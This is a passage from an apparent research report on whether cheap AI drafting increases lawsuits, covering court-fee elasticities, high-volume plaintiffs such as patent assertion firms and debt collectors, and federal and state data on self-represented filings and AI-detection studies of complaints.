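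The fees also affected bargaining. The hearing fee was a continuation cost, which a claimant had to pay only if the case had not settled. Because the loser normally bore it, it should in theory have acted like a weak form of the English rule. If the claimant's chance of winning is p, a £950 hearing fee lowers the least the claimant will accept by (1 − p) × £950 and raises the most the employer will pay by p × £950. If the two sides split the difference equally, a claim with a 10 percent chance of winning settles for £380 less than before, and one with a 90 percent chance settles for £380 more.

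That holds only for people who can afford £950. If an employer suspects that the claimant can't, it does better to wait and see whether she pays, whatever the merits of her claim. In the terms of the earlier models, her threat is no longer credible. The fee was supposed to encourage early settlement, but it gave some employers a reason to delay.

### Rough elasticities

An elasticity is the percentage change in demand when the price rises by 1 percent. Neither case gives one directly, because the fee started at zero, and a percentage rise from zero is undefined. One alternative is to calculate the fall in filings per $100 or £100 of fee. Another is to add the fee to claimants' existing expenses and the money value of their time and effort, and treat it as a rise in that total. This gives an elasticity, but it requires a guess at the total before the fee.

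The table does both. The American row uses the fall in the filing rate between 1995 and 1997, on the assumption that prisoners had previously paid nothing. The British rows apply the 66 percent fall in single claims to the lower fee and then to the higher one, because the overall fall mixes the two kinds of claim. Amounts are in each country's currency, and the falls per 100 units are compounded.

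| Change in fee | Fall in filings | Fall per 100 of fee | Elasticity if other costs were 200 | Elasticity if other costs were 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US prisoners, $0 to $150 | 39% | 28% | −0.9 | −3.5 |
| British employees, £0 to £390 | 66% | 24% | −1.0 | −3.3 |
| British employees, £0 to £1,200 | 66% | 9% | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The American estimates are probably too high because they include the effects of the three-strikes and grievance rules as well as those of the fee. The column with low other costs is more realistic for prisoners, who have plenty of time. The British estimates better isolate the effect of the fee, at least for the months before conciliation became compulsory. Waivers complicate both sets of estimates because some claimants paid a reduced fee or none.

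Relative to income, prisoners seem much less sensitive to price than employees. The $150 fee was 50 to 150 days' pay for a prisoner earning $1 to $3 a day, and it cut filings by at most 39 percent in the first two years. The British fees were 52 to 160 hours' pay at the 2017 minimum wage of £7.50 an hour, and filings fell by 66 percent. The difference is probably because prisoners could pay in instalments and had few other ways to press a complaint. A fee due in advance seems to keep out more people than one that is larger relative to their income but can be paid off slowly.

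### From fees to AI

Applying these figures to AI gives wildly different answers. In the running example, AI cuts the cost of filing from $3,405 to $425. With an elasticity of −0.6, the number of suits would roughly triple. With −3.5, it would rise about 1,500-fold, which is absurd. Treating pounds as dollars and applying the falls per 100 in reverse to the $2,980 saving gives 15 times as many suits with the lowest figure and about 17,000 times as many with the highest. Responses to a fee of a few hundred dollars cannot be extrapolated to a change this large.

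Even tripling may be too high an estimate for many disputes, because the $2,980 saving applies only to someone who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. A person who would have written her own complaint saves some evenings of work, but her filing cost falls by much less. The British forecast also shows the risk of borrowing an elasticity from elsewhere. Officials took theirs from the same country's civil courts, and it was far too low for the tribunals.

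Fees and AI also affect different obstacles to suing. A fee requires cash, so it stops people who have a good claim but no savings. AI mostly saves effort, or the money a lawyer would have charged. Prisoners had time to write complaints before AI existed, so easier drafting may help them less than it helps someone with a job and children who has never had a free week to learn court procedure.

Price increases and price cuts also affect different people. An increase deters people who were already suing, so filings cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The rise in filings after a cut has no such limit, because it comes from people with grievances who have never sued. If Arbel is right about how few claims people pursue, there are very many of them. Many stayed out of court because they did not know they had a claim. Abolishing a fee does not help them, but they may learn from a chatbot that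 their landlord or employer has broken the law. Filings could then rise even among people who were never deterred by the cost of suing.

Better information could also change which claims a fee deters. Schlanger thought the prisoners' fee screened poorly for merit because prisoners could not judge their odds, and the Supreme Court made a similar point about employees without legal advice. A claimant who learns from an AI system that she has a 3 percent chance of winning $20,000 has good reason not to pay a $411 fee, unless she expects a settlement. If she learns instead that her case is strong, the same fee will not stop her.

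## What earlier high-volume plaintiffs show about settlement pricing

Long before generative AI, some businesses made suing cheap by filing thousands of near-identical claims from templates. Usable records exist for four kinds of business: firms that buy patents to enforce them, film companies that sue internet subscribers, law firms that file arbitration claims in bulk, and companies that collect consumer debts. Many of their claims were legally sound, though it is seldom possible to tell which. It is easier to find out what defendants paid to settle and what refusing would have cost them.

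### Patent assertion

A patent assertion entity buys patents and makes money by licensing them to companies it says already use the inventions, or by suing those companies. It makes no products. Such firms usually keep their settlements confidential, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over business records, and it used that power on 22 of these firms. The FTC's *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016) covers their demands, lawsuits and licences from January 2009 to September 2014.

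Four of the 22 firms licensed large portfolios, mostly for more than $1 million and mostly without suing. The other 18, which brought 96 percent of the lawsuits, typically sued over one or two patents and settled for a lump sum. Over 30 percent of their licences brought in less than $50,000, and 77 percent brought in less than $300,000. According to a survey by an association of patent lawyers, defending such a suit to the end of discovery cost between $300,000 and $2.5 million in 2013, depending on the amount at stake. Most of these defendants therefore settled for less than the low end of that range.

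These 18 firms settled 76 percent of the cases that ended during the study. Two-thirds of the settlements came within a year of filing. Most of the other cases ended because a judge ruled for the defendant or the firm withdrew. In roughly 3,400 completed cases, the 22 firms reported winning damages three times.

If defendants had to go through discovery before these firms would give up, and the two sides split the savings from settling equally, settlements would be at least $150,000. The many payments below $50,000 suggest that defendants could have ended some suits for less than the cost of discovery, or that they bargained for more than half of the savings.

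The price also varied widely between defendants. The FTC compared 902 payments for 38 sets of identical patents and found that payments for the same set often differed by a factor of more than 20. A company that sells more of the disputed product would owe more, which explains some of the variation. But most of the payments were small, and the FTC thought companies might have differed more in how much they wanted to avoid litigation than in how much they needed the patents. Several agreements stated that the parties had set the royalty to avoid the cost of litigation. That wording also helps the patent owner, because a court might otherwise treat a low payment as the patent's market price.

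The FTC called these payments consistent with nuisance litigation. *The FTC's PAE Study Recommendations*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objects that the $300,000 benchmark comes from a single survey and that the FTC ignored legitimate reasons for settling below it. The second objection is strong, because a company that plainly infringes a patent worth $50,000 would settle for about $50,000, which is also what a company might pay to get rid of a worthless claim.

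The FTC could not determine what the firms spent on each claim. Most kept no record of it, and their lawyers often took a fixed share of the royalties instead of charging by the hour. A firm with that arrangement can continue a suit at little expense to itself. The FTC also saw a general advantage for patent assertion firms in discovery, which costs them less than it costs defendants because a company with no products has few documents to hand over.

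### Which companies the patent firms sued

In *Patent Trolls*, Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019) matched lawsuits from 2005 to 2015 with the accounts of publicly traded US companies to see whether plaintiffs chose their targets opportunistically. In an average year, a company had an 8.6 percent chance of being sued by a firm that makes no products or by an individual inventor. For a company with cash holdings one standard deviation higher, the chance was 16 percent. Neither manufacturers suing over patents nor people bringing injury, environmental or securities suits showed this preference for cash-rich defendants.

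The patent firms evidently cared about whether a company could pay, and much less about where the money came from. To test whether companies with more cash were sued simply because they had sold more of the infringing product, Cohen and colleagues separated each company's profits in lines of business that could use the disputed patent from its profits in lines that could not. A rise in profits from the related lines increased the chance of a suit by 0.71 percentage points, and an equally large rise from the unrelated lines increased it by 0.58 points.

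They also tended to sue companies with small legal teams, and companies busy with other lawsuits were about 19 percent more likely to become targets. Both results fit the models of nuisance suits, since responding costs more when a legal department is overstretched. The preference for cash-rich defendants fits less well, because in Rosenberg and Shavell's model a defendant's wealth doesn't affect the settlement as long as the defendant can afford to pay.

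Cohen and colleagues could not observe whether the defendants had infringed, and someone with a valid patent and a limited budget would also rather sue a company that can pay. So their results are strong evidence about how these firms chose defendants, but weaker evidence that the claims lacked merit. Small inventors suing on their own showed no significant preference for defendants with cash, so the pattern came mainly from the large firms that collect patents.

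### Letters, lawsuits and the patent office

The FTC found little sign that patent firms could save the expense of suing by sending letters that threatened to sue. Only 10 of the 18 litigating firms in its study sent letters, either themselves or through affiliates, and 93 percent of the group's licences followed a lawsuit. But the FTC had chosen firms by how many patents they held and how many companies they sued, so it could easily have missed others that relied on letters. MPHJ Technology Investments, which was not in the study, sent more than 9,000 letters to small businesses. An FTC complaint, which MPHJ settled in 2014, alleged that the company threatened imminent lawsuits but never filed any.

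If the finding holds more widely, defendants ignored letters because anyone could send one. AI could make a complaint almost as cheap to produce as a letter, but a defendant could not safely ignore a complaint.

A 2011 law restricted patent assertion firms' ability to sue many companies in one case, but it did not stop them from suing. In the data used by Cohen and colleagues, their lawsuits rose from 1,520 in 2011 to 3,319 in 2012, at least partly because they had to sue defendants separately. An extra court fee of a few hundred dollars hardly matters to a firm that expects tens of thousands from each defendant.

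Since 2012, defendants have also been able to ask a board at the US patent office to cancel a patent, which is usually cheaper than contesting it at trial. The office has recently refused many more of these requests. The *Patent Dispute Report* (2026) from Unified Patents, a company that challenges patents for its members, counts 106 petitions to the board in the third quarter of 2026, 70 percent fewer than a year earlier. Some defendants turned to another procedure, reexamination, but total challenges still fell 27 percent in the first nine months of the year.

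Patent owners that make no products filed 650 of the 1,166 patent lawsuits in that quarter, according to provisional figures. They had already sued more companies in 2025, when they added 2,236 defendants, according to *Q4 in Review* (2026) by RPX, a company that tracks patent litigation. The models predict more suits when defence becomes more expensive, but something else must have started this rise, because 2025 was the second year of growth in a row and the patent office tightened its policy only that year.

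### Copyright suits against unnamed subscribers

A film company can record the internet addresses of connections sharing its film, but it cannot see who is using them. It therefore sues an unnamed "John Doe", asks the court to make the internet provider identify the subscriber, and then offers to settle. Sag (2015), in *Copyright Trolling, An Empirical Study*, traced the rapid growth of these suits and found that many concerned pornography. In the federal district that includes Chicago, suits over pornography made up more than half of new copyright cases.

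The demands often run to thousands of dollars, according to TorrentFreak (2016), a news site about file sharing. Sag's *Copyright Trolling* describes the business as extracting settlements priced below the cost of defence. That is plausible if starting a defence costs anything like the $2,400 that the 2012 survey found for car accident cases, since a subscriber who hires a lawyer could quickly spend as much as the company demands.

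Subscribers also have other reasons to pay. US copyright law allows awards of up to $150,000 for deliberately copying a single work, without proof of any loss. A person accused of downloading pornography may also pay to keep the accusation private, even if it is false. The simplest models of nuisance suits leave out this motive, but it raises the most a defendant will pay, just as a lawyer's bill does.

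A company that pays a $350 court fee to sue 1,000 subscribers in one suit spends 35 cents per person, but suing them one at a time costs $350 each. TorrentFreak reports that the number of people sued fell by 84 percent after 2010. The number of suits still grew. Techdirt's *Prenda May Be Dead, But Copyright Trolling Still Going Strong* (2017) quotes Sag's count that John Doe suits made up 52 percent of all US copyright cases in 2014 and 58 percent in 2015. The likely explanation is that companies switched from naming thousands of people in a few suits to filing thousands of suits against one person each.

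Three plaintiffs brought more than 93 percent of the John Doe suits in 2014, according to the study that TorrentFreak's *Piracy Lawsuits Dominated By Just Three Movie Companies* summarises. One of them, Malibu Media, brought over 41.5 percent of all copyright suits in the country. Balganesh and Gelbach dispute Sag's account of the trend, arguing that outliers distort it and that the result depends on what one counts. Filings dipped slightly after Malibu lost a case at summary judgment in January 2016, but they were rising again by early 2017.

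Court records do not show how many subscribers had copied the film or how many paid, because a company that withdraws its suit need not tell the court whether it received any money. Sag and Haskell argue that the typical complaint is a poorly substantiated form that companies use against infringers and non-infringers alike. An internet address identifies an account, which a whole household or a neighbour may use. But somebody on that connection may well have shared the film, and in many cases it was presumably the subscriber. Since a lawyer costs infringers and non-infringers about the same, the same demand can lead both to settle.

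### Mass arbitration

Many US companies require workers or customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually and to give up the right to join a class action. These terms used to protect companies from small claims, because few people would go to arbitration alone over a few hundred dollars. Some law firms then began signing up thousands of clients and filing all their claims at once.

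Judge William Alsup's *Order re Motion to Compel Arbitration* (2020) describes one such campaign against DoorDash, a food-delivery company. DoorDash's contract sent disputes to the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which charged each claimant $300 and the company $1,900 per claim. In August and September 2019, one law firm filed claims for 6,250 couriers, who said DoorDash had wrongly classified them as independent contractors instead of employees. The couriers paid over $1.2 million in fees, but DoorDash refused to pay the nearly $12 million it owed, citing deficiencies in the claims, so the AAA closed the files.

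DoorDash's fee alone would have given even a hopeless claim some value. A company certain to win would still avoid a $1,900 fee by settling before it was due. If it split that saving equally with the claimant, it would pay $950, and a claimant who had already paid the $300 fee would clear $650. Across 6,250 claims, claimants would clear about $4 million, even ignoring the company's own legal fees.

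Miller (2023), writing from the defence side, complains that companies have to pay fees before they can assess the claims or even check that the claimants are their customers or employees. If a company refuses, a court may order it to pay anyway, or hold that it has lost its right to arbitrate, which exposes it to the class action it was trying to avoid. The arbitration provider may also stop taking its cases. Letters quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts show that the AAA did this to another delivery company, Postmates, after Postmates failed to pay fees in an earlier campaign.

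Alsup ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 of the couriers. The fees for starting those cases came to nearly $10 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash Got Its Arbitration Wish, Costing Millions Upfront* (2020). He refused to order arbitration for another 869 because their lawyers had submitted only brief statements that did not show which agreement each courier had accepted. He also warned the law firm that it would have to reimburse DoorDash's costs for any courier it had no authority to represent.

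The order did not decide whether DoorDash had misclassified anyone. Other couriers had made the same accusation in a class action, which DoorDash first tried to get dismissed on the grounds that couriers had to arbitrate. It later agreed to a settlement, which was awaiting court approval, so the claims were evidently worth something. A sound claim for a few hundred dollars in unpaid wages put little pressure on DoorDash to settle while each courier had to bring it alone. The arbitration fees increased that pressure, but they would have increased it just as much if the claim had been baseless.

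DoorDash could also change the terms of arbitration and, unlike most defendants in court, help write the rules for the claims against it. From May 2019 its lawyers discussed the problem of fees with a rival arbitration provider, the International Institute for Conflict Prevention & Resolution. The provider later sent them drafts of a new procedure for mass claims and incorporated their comments. It published the procedure that November, and DoorDash began asking couriers to accept a new contract that used it.

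Later claimants have had more trouble forcing companies to pay. Nearly 50,000 consumers persuaded a district court to make Samsung pay over $4 million in initial fees, or about $80 per claim. Gibson Dunn, which represented DoorDash in the earlier dispute, recounts in *Recent Developments in Arbitration Agreements and Mass Arbitration* (2024) that an appeals court reversed the order. The consumers had supplied their demands, a spreadsheet of names and addresses, and a copy of Samsung's terms, but the court held that these did not prove they had agreed to arbitrate.

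In both cases, the lawyers easily produced thousands of claims but found it harder to prove that each client had an agreement with the company. AI could help collect that evidence, but somebody would still have to get a reliable statement from each person.

### Debt collection

Patent and copyright claimants often profit from settlements, but debt collectors can profit when the defendant does nothing. Many collectors are debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid accounts from lenders and sue the borrowers for the full balance.

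The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend studied the largest filers in US state courts between 2004 and 2020. *Decreasing Supply to the Assembly Line of Debt Collection Litigation* (2022), a response to his work, repeats his main findings that debt cases make up most civil suits, defendants rarely contest them, and plaintiffs win the overwhelming majority. Across the 20 court systems he compared, ten companies brought an average of about 23 percent of the debt suits. According to the response, lopsided debt litigation is as old as the United States, so software did not create it.

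When a defendant fails to appear, courts routinely enter a default judgment for the collector. *Default Procedures* (2025) argues that judges often do this with little or no examination of the facts because they treat absence as a concession. But people miss court for many other reasons, and some never receive proper notice of the suit. Even defendants who appear seldom have a lawyer. In California, between 95 and 99 percent of defendants in debt collection cases are unrepresented, according to the Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation*.

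Suppose a collector sues for $2,000, spends $200 to file, and drops every case in which the defendant responds. If 70 percent of defendants default and the collector recovers half of what the court awards, it receives an average of $700 per suit and makes $500 after the filing cost. The response rate would have to reach 80 percent before the collector stopped making a profit.

Rosenberg and Shavell's model allows this outcome, but only when defending costs more than losing. Hiring a lawyer to contest a $2,000 debt could easily cost more than $2,000, so even someone who does not owe the money may have no good reason to hire one. The collector then does not need to settle for less than it claims.

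Some debt cases end in an agreement. Rosenbloom (2026) describes courts that encourage borrowers to talk to the collector's lawyer. These borrowers may settle because they expect to lose or don't know they have a defence, which is different from paying to avoid a lawyer's bill.

Most of these borrowers probably owe somebody money, but the collector may have the wrong person or the wrong amount, or may have sued too late. A high default rate doesn't show how common these mistakes are, because nobody checks the claims. In 2014, California began requiring better documentation from debt buyers. Researchers at the Debt Collection Lab and the University of California, Berkeley, found that the law reduced default judgments for at least a few years and delayed judgments by ten weeks. Some of the judgments it prevented may have been for debts that people owed but the collector could no longer document.

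AI could hurt debt collectors more than it helps them. They already have templates and staff who file suits full time, so cheaper drafting saves them little. But a borrower who can use AI to write a competent answer in an evening turns a profitable default judgment into a contested case, and the collector may then decide that proving a $2,000 debt is not worth the trouble.

### What set the price

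| Business | Claimant's cost per claim | Typical price | Defendant's cost of fighting | Usual outcome | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent assertion | Unknown; lawyers often took a share of the royalties | Under $300,000 in 77% of licences | $300,000 to $2.5 million through discovery | Settlement in 76% of completed cases | Challenges at the patent office, now less available |
| Copyright suits | Cents of court fee in a mass suit; the whole fee in a single one | Often thousands of dollars | Probably thousands of dollars for a lawyer | Settlement or withdrawal, in unknown proportions | Suing people one at a time |
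| Mass arbitration (DoorDash) | $300 fee, plus the cost of signing up clients | Not public at the time of the order | $1,900 fee, plus lawyers | Company refused to pay; judge ordered 5,010 arbitrations | New procedures and proof of each agreement |
| Debt collection | Court fee and a form complaint | The whole debt | Often more than the debt | Default judgment | Documentation rules |

In the first three businesses, the cost of defending a suit gave the claimant leverage whether or not the claim was good. In debt collection, that cost often kept the defendant from fighting at all. The outcome depended on who was being sued. A company with lawyers will usually answer a complaint and can negotiate a settlement based on what answering would cost. An individual without a lawyer may lose the full amount by default, so individuals and very small businesses are most at risk if weak claims become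 cheap to file.

The effect of a higher filing cost depended on how much claimants could collect. When film companies had to pay a separate fee for each subscriber, they sued far fewer people, because the fee took a noticeable share of a settlement worth a few thousand dollars. Patent firms in a similar position filed more lawsuits instead. A flat fee is therefore most likely to discourage claims that settle for small sums, as the British tribunal fees did.

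Drafting was already cheap in all four businesses, so AI will not transform their costs. But it could let other people draft claims cheaply, which only a few organisations could do before. In the FTC's study, five firms brought 76 percent of the suits filed by litigating patent firms, and three film companies brought nearly all the John Doe suits. Courts could pressure such plaintiffs one at a time, as Alsup did when he threatened to make one law firm pay DoorDash's costs. If thousands of people each file one weak claim with a chatbot's help, penalising one of them will have little effect on the rest.

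## What court records show since 2022

About 41,000 federal civil suits in fiscal year 2025 involved someone without a lawyer, almost twice the average before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Most of the new filers seem to be individuals with a single grievance, unlike the patent firms and debt buyers. Federal records show who filed, the type of case and roughly how it ended, but not how much a defendant paid to settle or why it agreed to pay. They therefore can't establish whether the increase in suits includes more nuisance suits.

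### The rise in self-represented suits

Shah and Levy counted the civil cases filed in federal district courts since fiscal year 2005. They left out prisoners' petitions and organised mass litigation, such as thousands of suits over one faulty product.

| Fiscal year | Pro se cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
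| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Courts received about 31,000 more cases in 2025 than in an average year before 2023, and pro se cases made up 59 percent of the increase. Plaintiffs without lawyers accounted for the growth in pro se cases. In a second federal database, which records whether each side has a lawyer, cases with only a pro se plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with only a pro se defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

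*The New Pro Se* analysed about 2.8 million filings and found much the same thing. Pro se plaintiffs brought 11.3 percent of cases before ChatGPT and 16.9 percent afterwards, reaching 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The study tested whether this continued an older trend by fitting a line to the quarters before ChatGPT and comparing it with later quarters. The share did not clearly jump when ChatGPT was released, but its growth rose from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to about three points a year. By the end of the period, the share was roughly eight points above the earlier trend. One would expect this pattern if people slowly discovered that a chatbot could draft a complaint, though other gradual changes could also produce it.

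The number of suits rose by about 79 percent, less than the response to court fees would suggest. Even the lowest elasticity from the prison and tribunal fees implied that suits would triple. Many of the new filers may have saved much less than the lawyer's fee assumed in that estimate, and many people with grievances may not have asked a chatbot about them yet.

### Who files without a lawyer

Shah and Levy explain the pattern with a model in which, as in Zhang and colleagues', a person can give up, hire a lawyer or sue alone. The value of a lawyer to her, V, is the extra amount she expects to win with one plus the effort it saves her. If she sues, she hires a lawyer when V is at least the price, p. AI makes her own drafting easier and better, which lowers V by some amount a. Everyone whose V was between p and p + a now does without a lawyer. If f(p) is the density of filers whose V is close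 to the price, the pro se share rises by approximately

a × f(p).

Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and AI lowers V, the value a litigant places on having one, by $1,000. If 10 percent of people with civil rights claims had valued a lawyer at between $5,000 and $6,000, the pro se share of those cases would rise by 10 percentage points. If only 1 percent of patent owners had, the pro se share of patent cases would rise by one point.

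The formula counts only people who would have sued with a lawyer. The wider model also includes people who would not have sued at all, and they appear to be the larger group. In *The New Pro Se*, pro se plaintiffs filed about 2,300 more cases per quarter after ChatGPT, while represented filings fell by about 1,000. Even if all 1,000 had become pro se cases, they would account for less than half of the increase. Shah and Levy, who used different counts and years, found represented filings essentially flat. They note that some people could still have dropped their lawyers if enough others began suing with one to offset them.

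To test the model, Shah and Levy ranked 86 categories of case by how often people had represented themselves (pro se) before AI, then split them into two groups with about equal numbers of cases. The "simple" group includes civil rights cases, 51 percent of which were pro se, and employment discrimination cases, at 18 percent. The "complex" group includes patent and product liability cases, at 3 and 4 percent. Since 2022 the pro se share has risen sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. About 63 percent of the simple cases are new disputes in categories for which the federal courts publish a fill-in complaint form. Shah and Levy classify none of the complex cases this way, but 30 percent of the complex cases ask a judge to review an earlier decision, and the courts publish forms for some of those too, including Social Security cases.

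This is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it appears, because another cause could produce a chart much like Shah and Levy's. If rising legal fees, for example, increased self-representation by half in every category, a category that started at 40 percent would gain 20 points and one that started at 4 percent would gain two. The finer breakdown in *The New Pro Se* also only partly matches the model's predictions. The pro se share rose from 28 to 36 percent in civil rights cases and hardly changed in intellectual property cases, as predicted, but it fell in immigration cases and, despite the court form, in Social Security cases.

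Cheap drafting can help people with sound claims go to court, as a rise in immigration suits in Vermont shows. Pro se cases there went from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs had applications pending with the federal immigration agency, some for two years or more, and asked the court to order a decision. Online groups exchanged instructions, and one Reddit guide recommended having Microsoft's Copilot write the petition and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. The plaintiffs wanted decisions rather than money, and the agency could end each suit by deciding the application. Excluding Vermont lowers the national pro se share for 2024 by only half a percentage point.

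Most of the new filers also seem to have paid the filing fee. According to *The New Pro Se*, the share of pro se plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42 to 36 percent. Based on the study's filing counts, waived cases rose by about 31 percent and paid cases by about 72 percent, so paid cases made up roughly three-quarters of the increase. One of the new litigants in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* is a software engineering manager at Google who speaks English as a second language, has no legal training, and drafted his complaints with AI. The fee of about $400 was probably never the main obstacle for people like him.

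### Whether the rise began before ChatGPT

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy attributed to AI a trend that had other causes. Filings began to rise in 2021, two years before most people had used a chatbot. Household debt was growing, and people who fall behind on their bills cannot afford lawyers. Pro se filings had also risen without AI, by 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis.

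The rise in the pro se share fits the timing of ChatGPT's release, but the early part of the rise was mostly a recovery from the pandemic. In the database that Shah and Levy used for case outcomes, which gives somewhat higher shares than the official counts, the pro se share was 14.1 percent in fiscal 2019, fell to 12.5 percent in 2021 and returned to 14.1 percent in 2022. Fiscal 2022 ended two months before ChatGPT's release. The share then rose to 14.9, 17.1 and 19.9 percent in the next three years. Recovery can't explain this increase of nearly six points, because the share had already returned to its 2019 level.

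The earlier surge is a better objection. According to Georgetown Law's figures, the pro se share rose from 10 to 14 percent in the four years after 2008, so there has been at least one large swing around the long-run average of 11 percent. The recent rise is faster but not unprecedented.

Debt explains the details less well. Georgetown Law observes that people who fall behind on their debts get sued, which would increase the number of defendants without lawyers, but that number has fallen. Debt could still leave someone unable to pay a lawyer to bring a claim against an employer or a landlord, and the federal data cannot rule this out.

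The response also offers a political explanation. In 2025 the federal government dropped or scaled back dozens of consumer protection cases, and many of its civil rights lawyers left. People who might once have relied on an agency may have had to sue for themselves. These changes cannot explain the growth in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of administration. They could have contributed to the jump of about 10,000 cases the following year, especially since people often bring consumer and civil rights claims without a lawyer.

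Shah and Levy do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Chatbots became available to everyone at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of Americans without AI. They can rule out purely local causes, because in all but six states the 2025 count was higher than in any year before ChatGPT. But this does not separate the effect of AI from the effects of the national economy or a change in national policy.

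### Signs of AI in the complaints

The text of the complaints is more direct evidence. Shah and Levy drew 200 federal complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot to write one. It flagged 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. With only 200 complaints sampled per year, the share for all federal complaints in early 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 24 percent.

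*The New Pro Se* applied its own measure of AI writing to 12,842 complaints by pro se plaintiffs in civil rights cases and "other statutory" cases, a mixed group of suits under federal laws. It scored each complaint on three features common in AI prose: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words, and a varied vocabulary. A complaint counts as AI-flagged if its average rank on the three is above the 75th percentile. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score that high, so the study subtracts their share. That leaves 13.9 percent of free-form complaints and 4.3 percent of those on court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

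In one of the study's checks on this measure, all three features were high in the same complaint 1.3 times as often as expected by chance before ChatGPT and 2.6 times as often afterwards, which suggests a common cause. The share of flagged complaints also rose in step with the number of ChatGPT users, but this is weaker evidence because almost anything that grew steadily over those years would have done the same.

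The Stanford study *Detection Objection* examined complaints from four state courts. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third of the Santa Clara County complaints examined in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that both figures exclude debt collection cases. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the share of Santa Clara complaints by people without lawyers that showed signs of AI rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026. About a third of the complaints that lawyers filed also showed signs of AI.

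| Source | Complaints | Period | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Levy | Federal, mostly by lawyers | Early 2026 | 18% |
| *The New Pro Se* | Federal, pro se, two categories, not on forms | December 2022 to September 2025 | 13.9% above the earlier level |
| Stanford HAI | Santa Clara County | 2026 | Over a third |
| Focal News | Santa Clara County, pro se only | 2026 | 72% |

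The percentages differ partly because the studies looked at different courts, years and filers, but the choice of method can matter even more. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and repeats stock phrases, which gives a detector less evidence. Its developers may also never have trained it on complaints.

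To choose sensible settings, the researchers used nearly 1,000 filings that they knew AI had helped to write, because judges had found invented citations in them. They compared new complaints with these filings and with complaints from before ChatGPT. As a hypothetical example of this general kind of correction, suppose a detector gives a high score to 5 percent of old complaints, 80 percent of filings with invented citations and 30 percent of new complaints. The new complaints then look like a mixture of two-thirds old writing and one-third AI writing, because two-thirds of 5 percent plus one-third of 80 percent is 30 percent.

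The method corrects for false alarms and misses, but it depends on the examples. People who leave invented cases in a court filing are careless users of AI. A lawyer who edits an AI draft may leave fewer traces, so the method could underestimate AI use, particularly by lawyers. Stanford HAI describes the estimates as conservative.

Georgetown Law objects to Pangram for similar reasons. The evaluation that Shah and Levy relied on did not include legal documents, and other detectors have wrongly flagged people who write English as a second language. Shah and Levy's test on older complaints partly answers this objection, because Pangram flagged only one in 800, and a detector that mistook ordinary legal prose for AI would have flagged more. The test is weaker evidence about pro se litigants, who are scarce in the archive from which the sample came. Georgetown Law incorrectly describes the whole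 sample as self-represented. *The New Pro Se* is less open to the objection because it compares pro se complaints with earlier pro se complaints, and people with imperfect English were also suing before 2022.

Older complaints can't be used to measure how many AI drafts a detector misses. The Stanford researchers found that Pangram and another detector either failed to spot AI in legal filings or needed extensive tuning. Shah and Levy's 18 percent is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. In all three studies, the share rose steeply from nearly zero. None of them can establish whether a particular person used AI or would have sued without it.

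AI-flagged complaints differ from the rest in ways that matter for the models. In *The New Pro Se*, the typical flagged complaint that was not on a form had 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in an unflagged one. In 79 percent of flagged complaints, the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70 percent of unflagged ones. Some of these plaintiffs may have sued elsewhere before, but the difference makes it unlikely that a few serial litigants with chatbots account for most flagged complaints. Shah and Levy's preliminary comparison of surnames similarly found that existing pro se filers suing more often explained only a small part of the growth.

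### State courts

State courts handle over 90 percent of American civil cases, and their filings have grown too. The National Center for State Courts counted 11.3 million new civil cases in 2022 and 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Contract disputes drove the increase. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the centre, said nobody knew whether AI was responsible, but that she could see nothing in the economy that would raise contract cases while injury and property cases stayed level.

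AI is unlikely to explain much of that increase. Detectors found hardly any AI text in federal complaints in 2023, and AI use would have had to spread very quickly to produce 1.2 million additional cases. Contract cases include debt collection, where companies had been filing from templates for decades. Courts were also still recovering from the pandemic, and household debt was rising, so Georgetown Law's explanation fits these cases better than the federal ones.

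The Santa Clara figures show that AI use among people without lawyers nearly quadrupled in two years, but not how many more people sued. A national count for 2026 would be more informative, especially if it separated pro se plaintiffs from debt collectors.

### What happened after filing

The outcomes of recent and older cases are hard to compare because many recent cases have not finished. Suppose half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen. Cases filed long ago lasted a year on average. Among cases filed nine months ago, only the six-month ones have ended, so the average length seems to have fallen to six months even though nothing has changed.

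Shah and Levy track every case for the same length of time, usually 180 days, and drop any case filed too recently to have had that long. They then calculate what share of the remaining cases ended within that time and record how those cases ended. This makes a case from 2016 comparable with one from 2025, but only over the first six months. If a defendant pays after two years, the payment is not counted among the outcomes.

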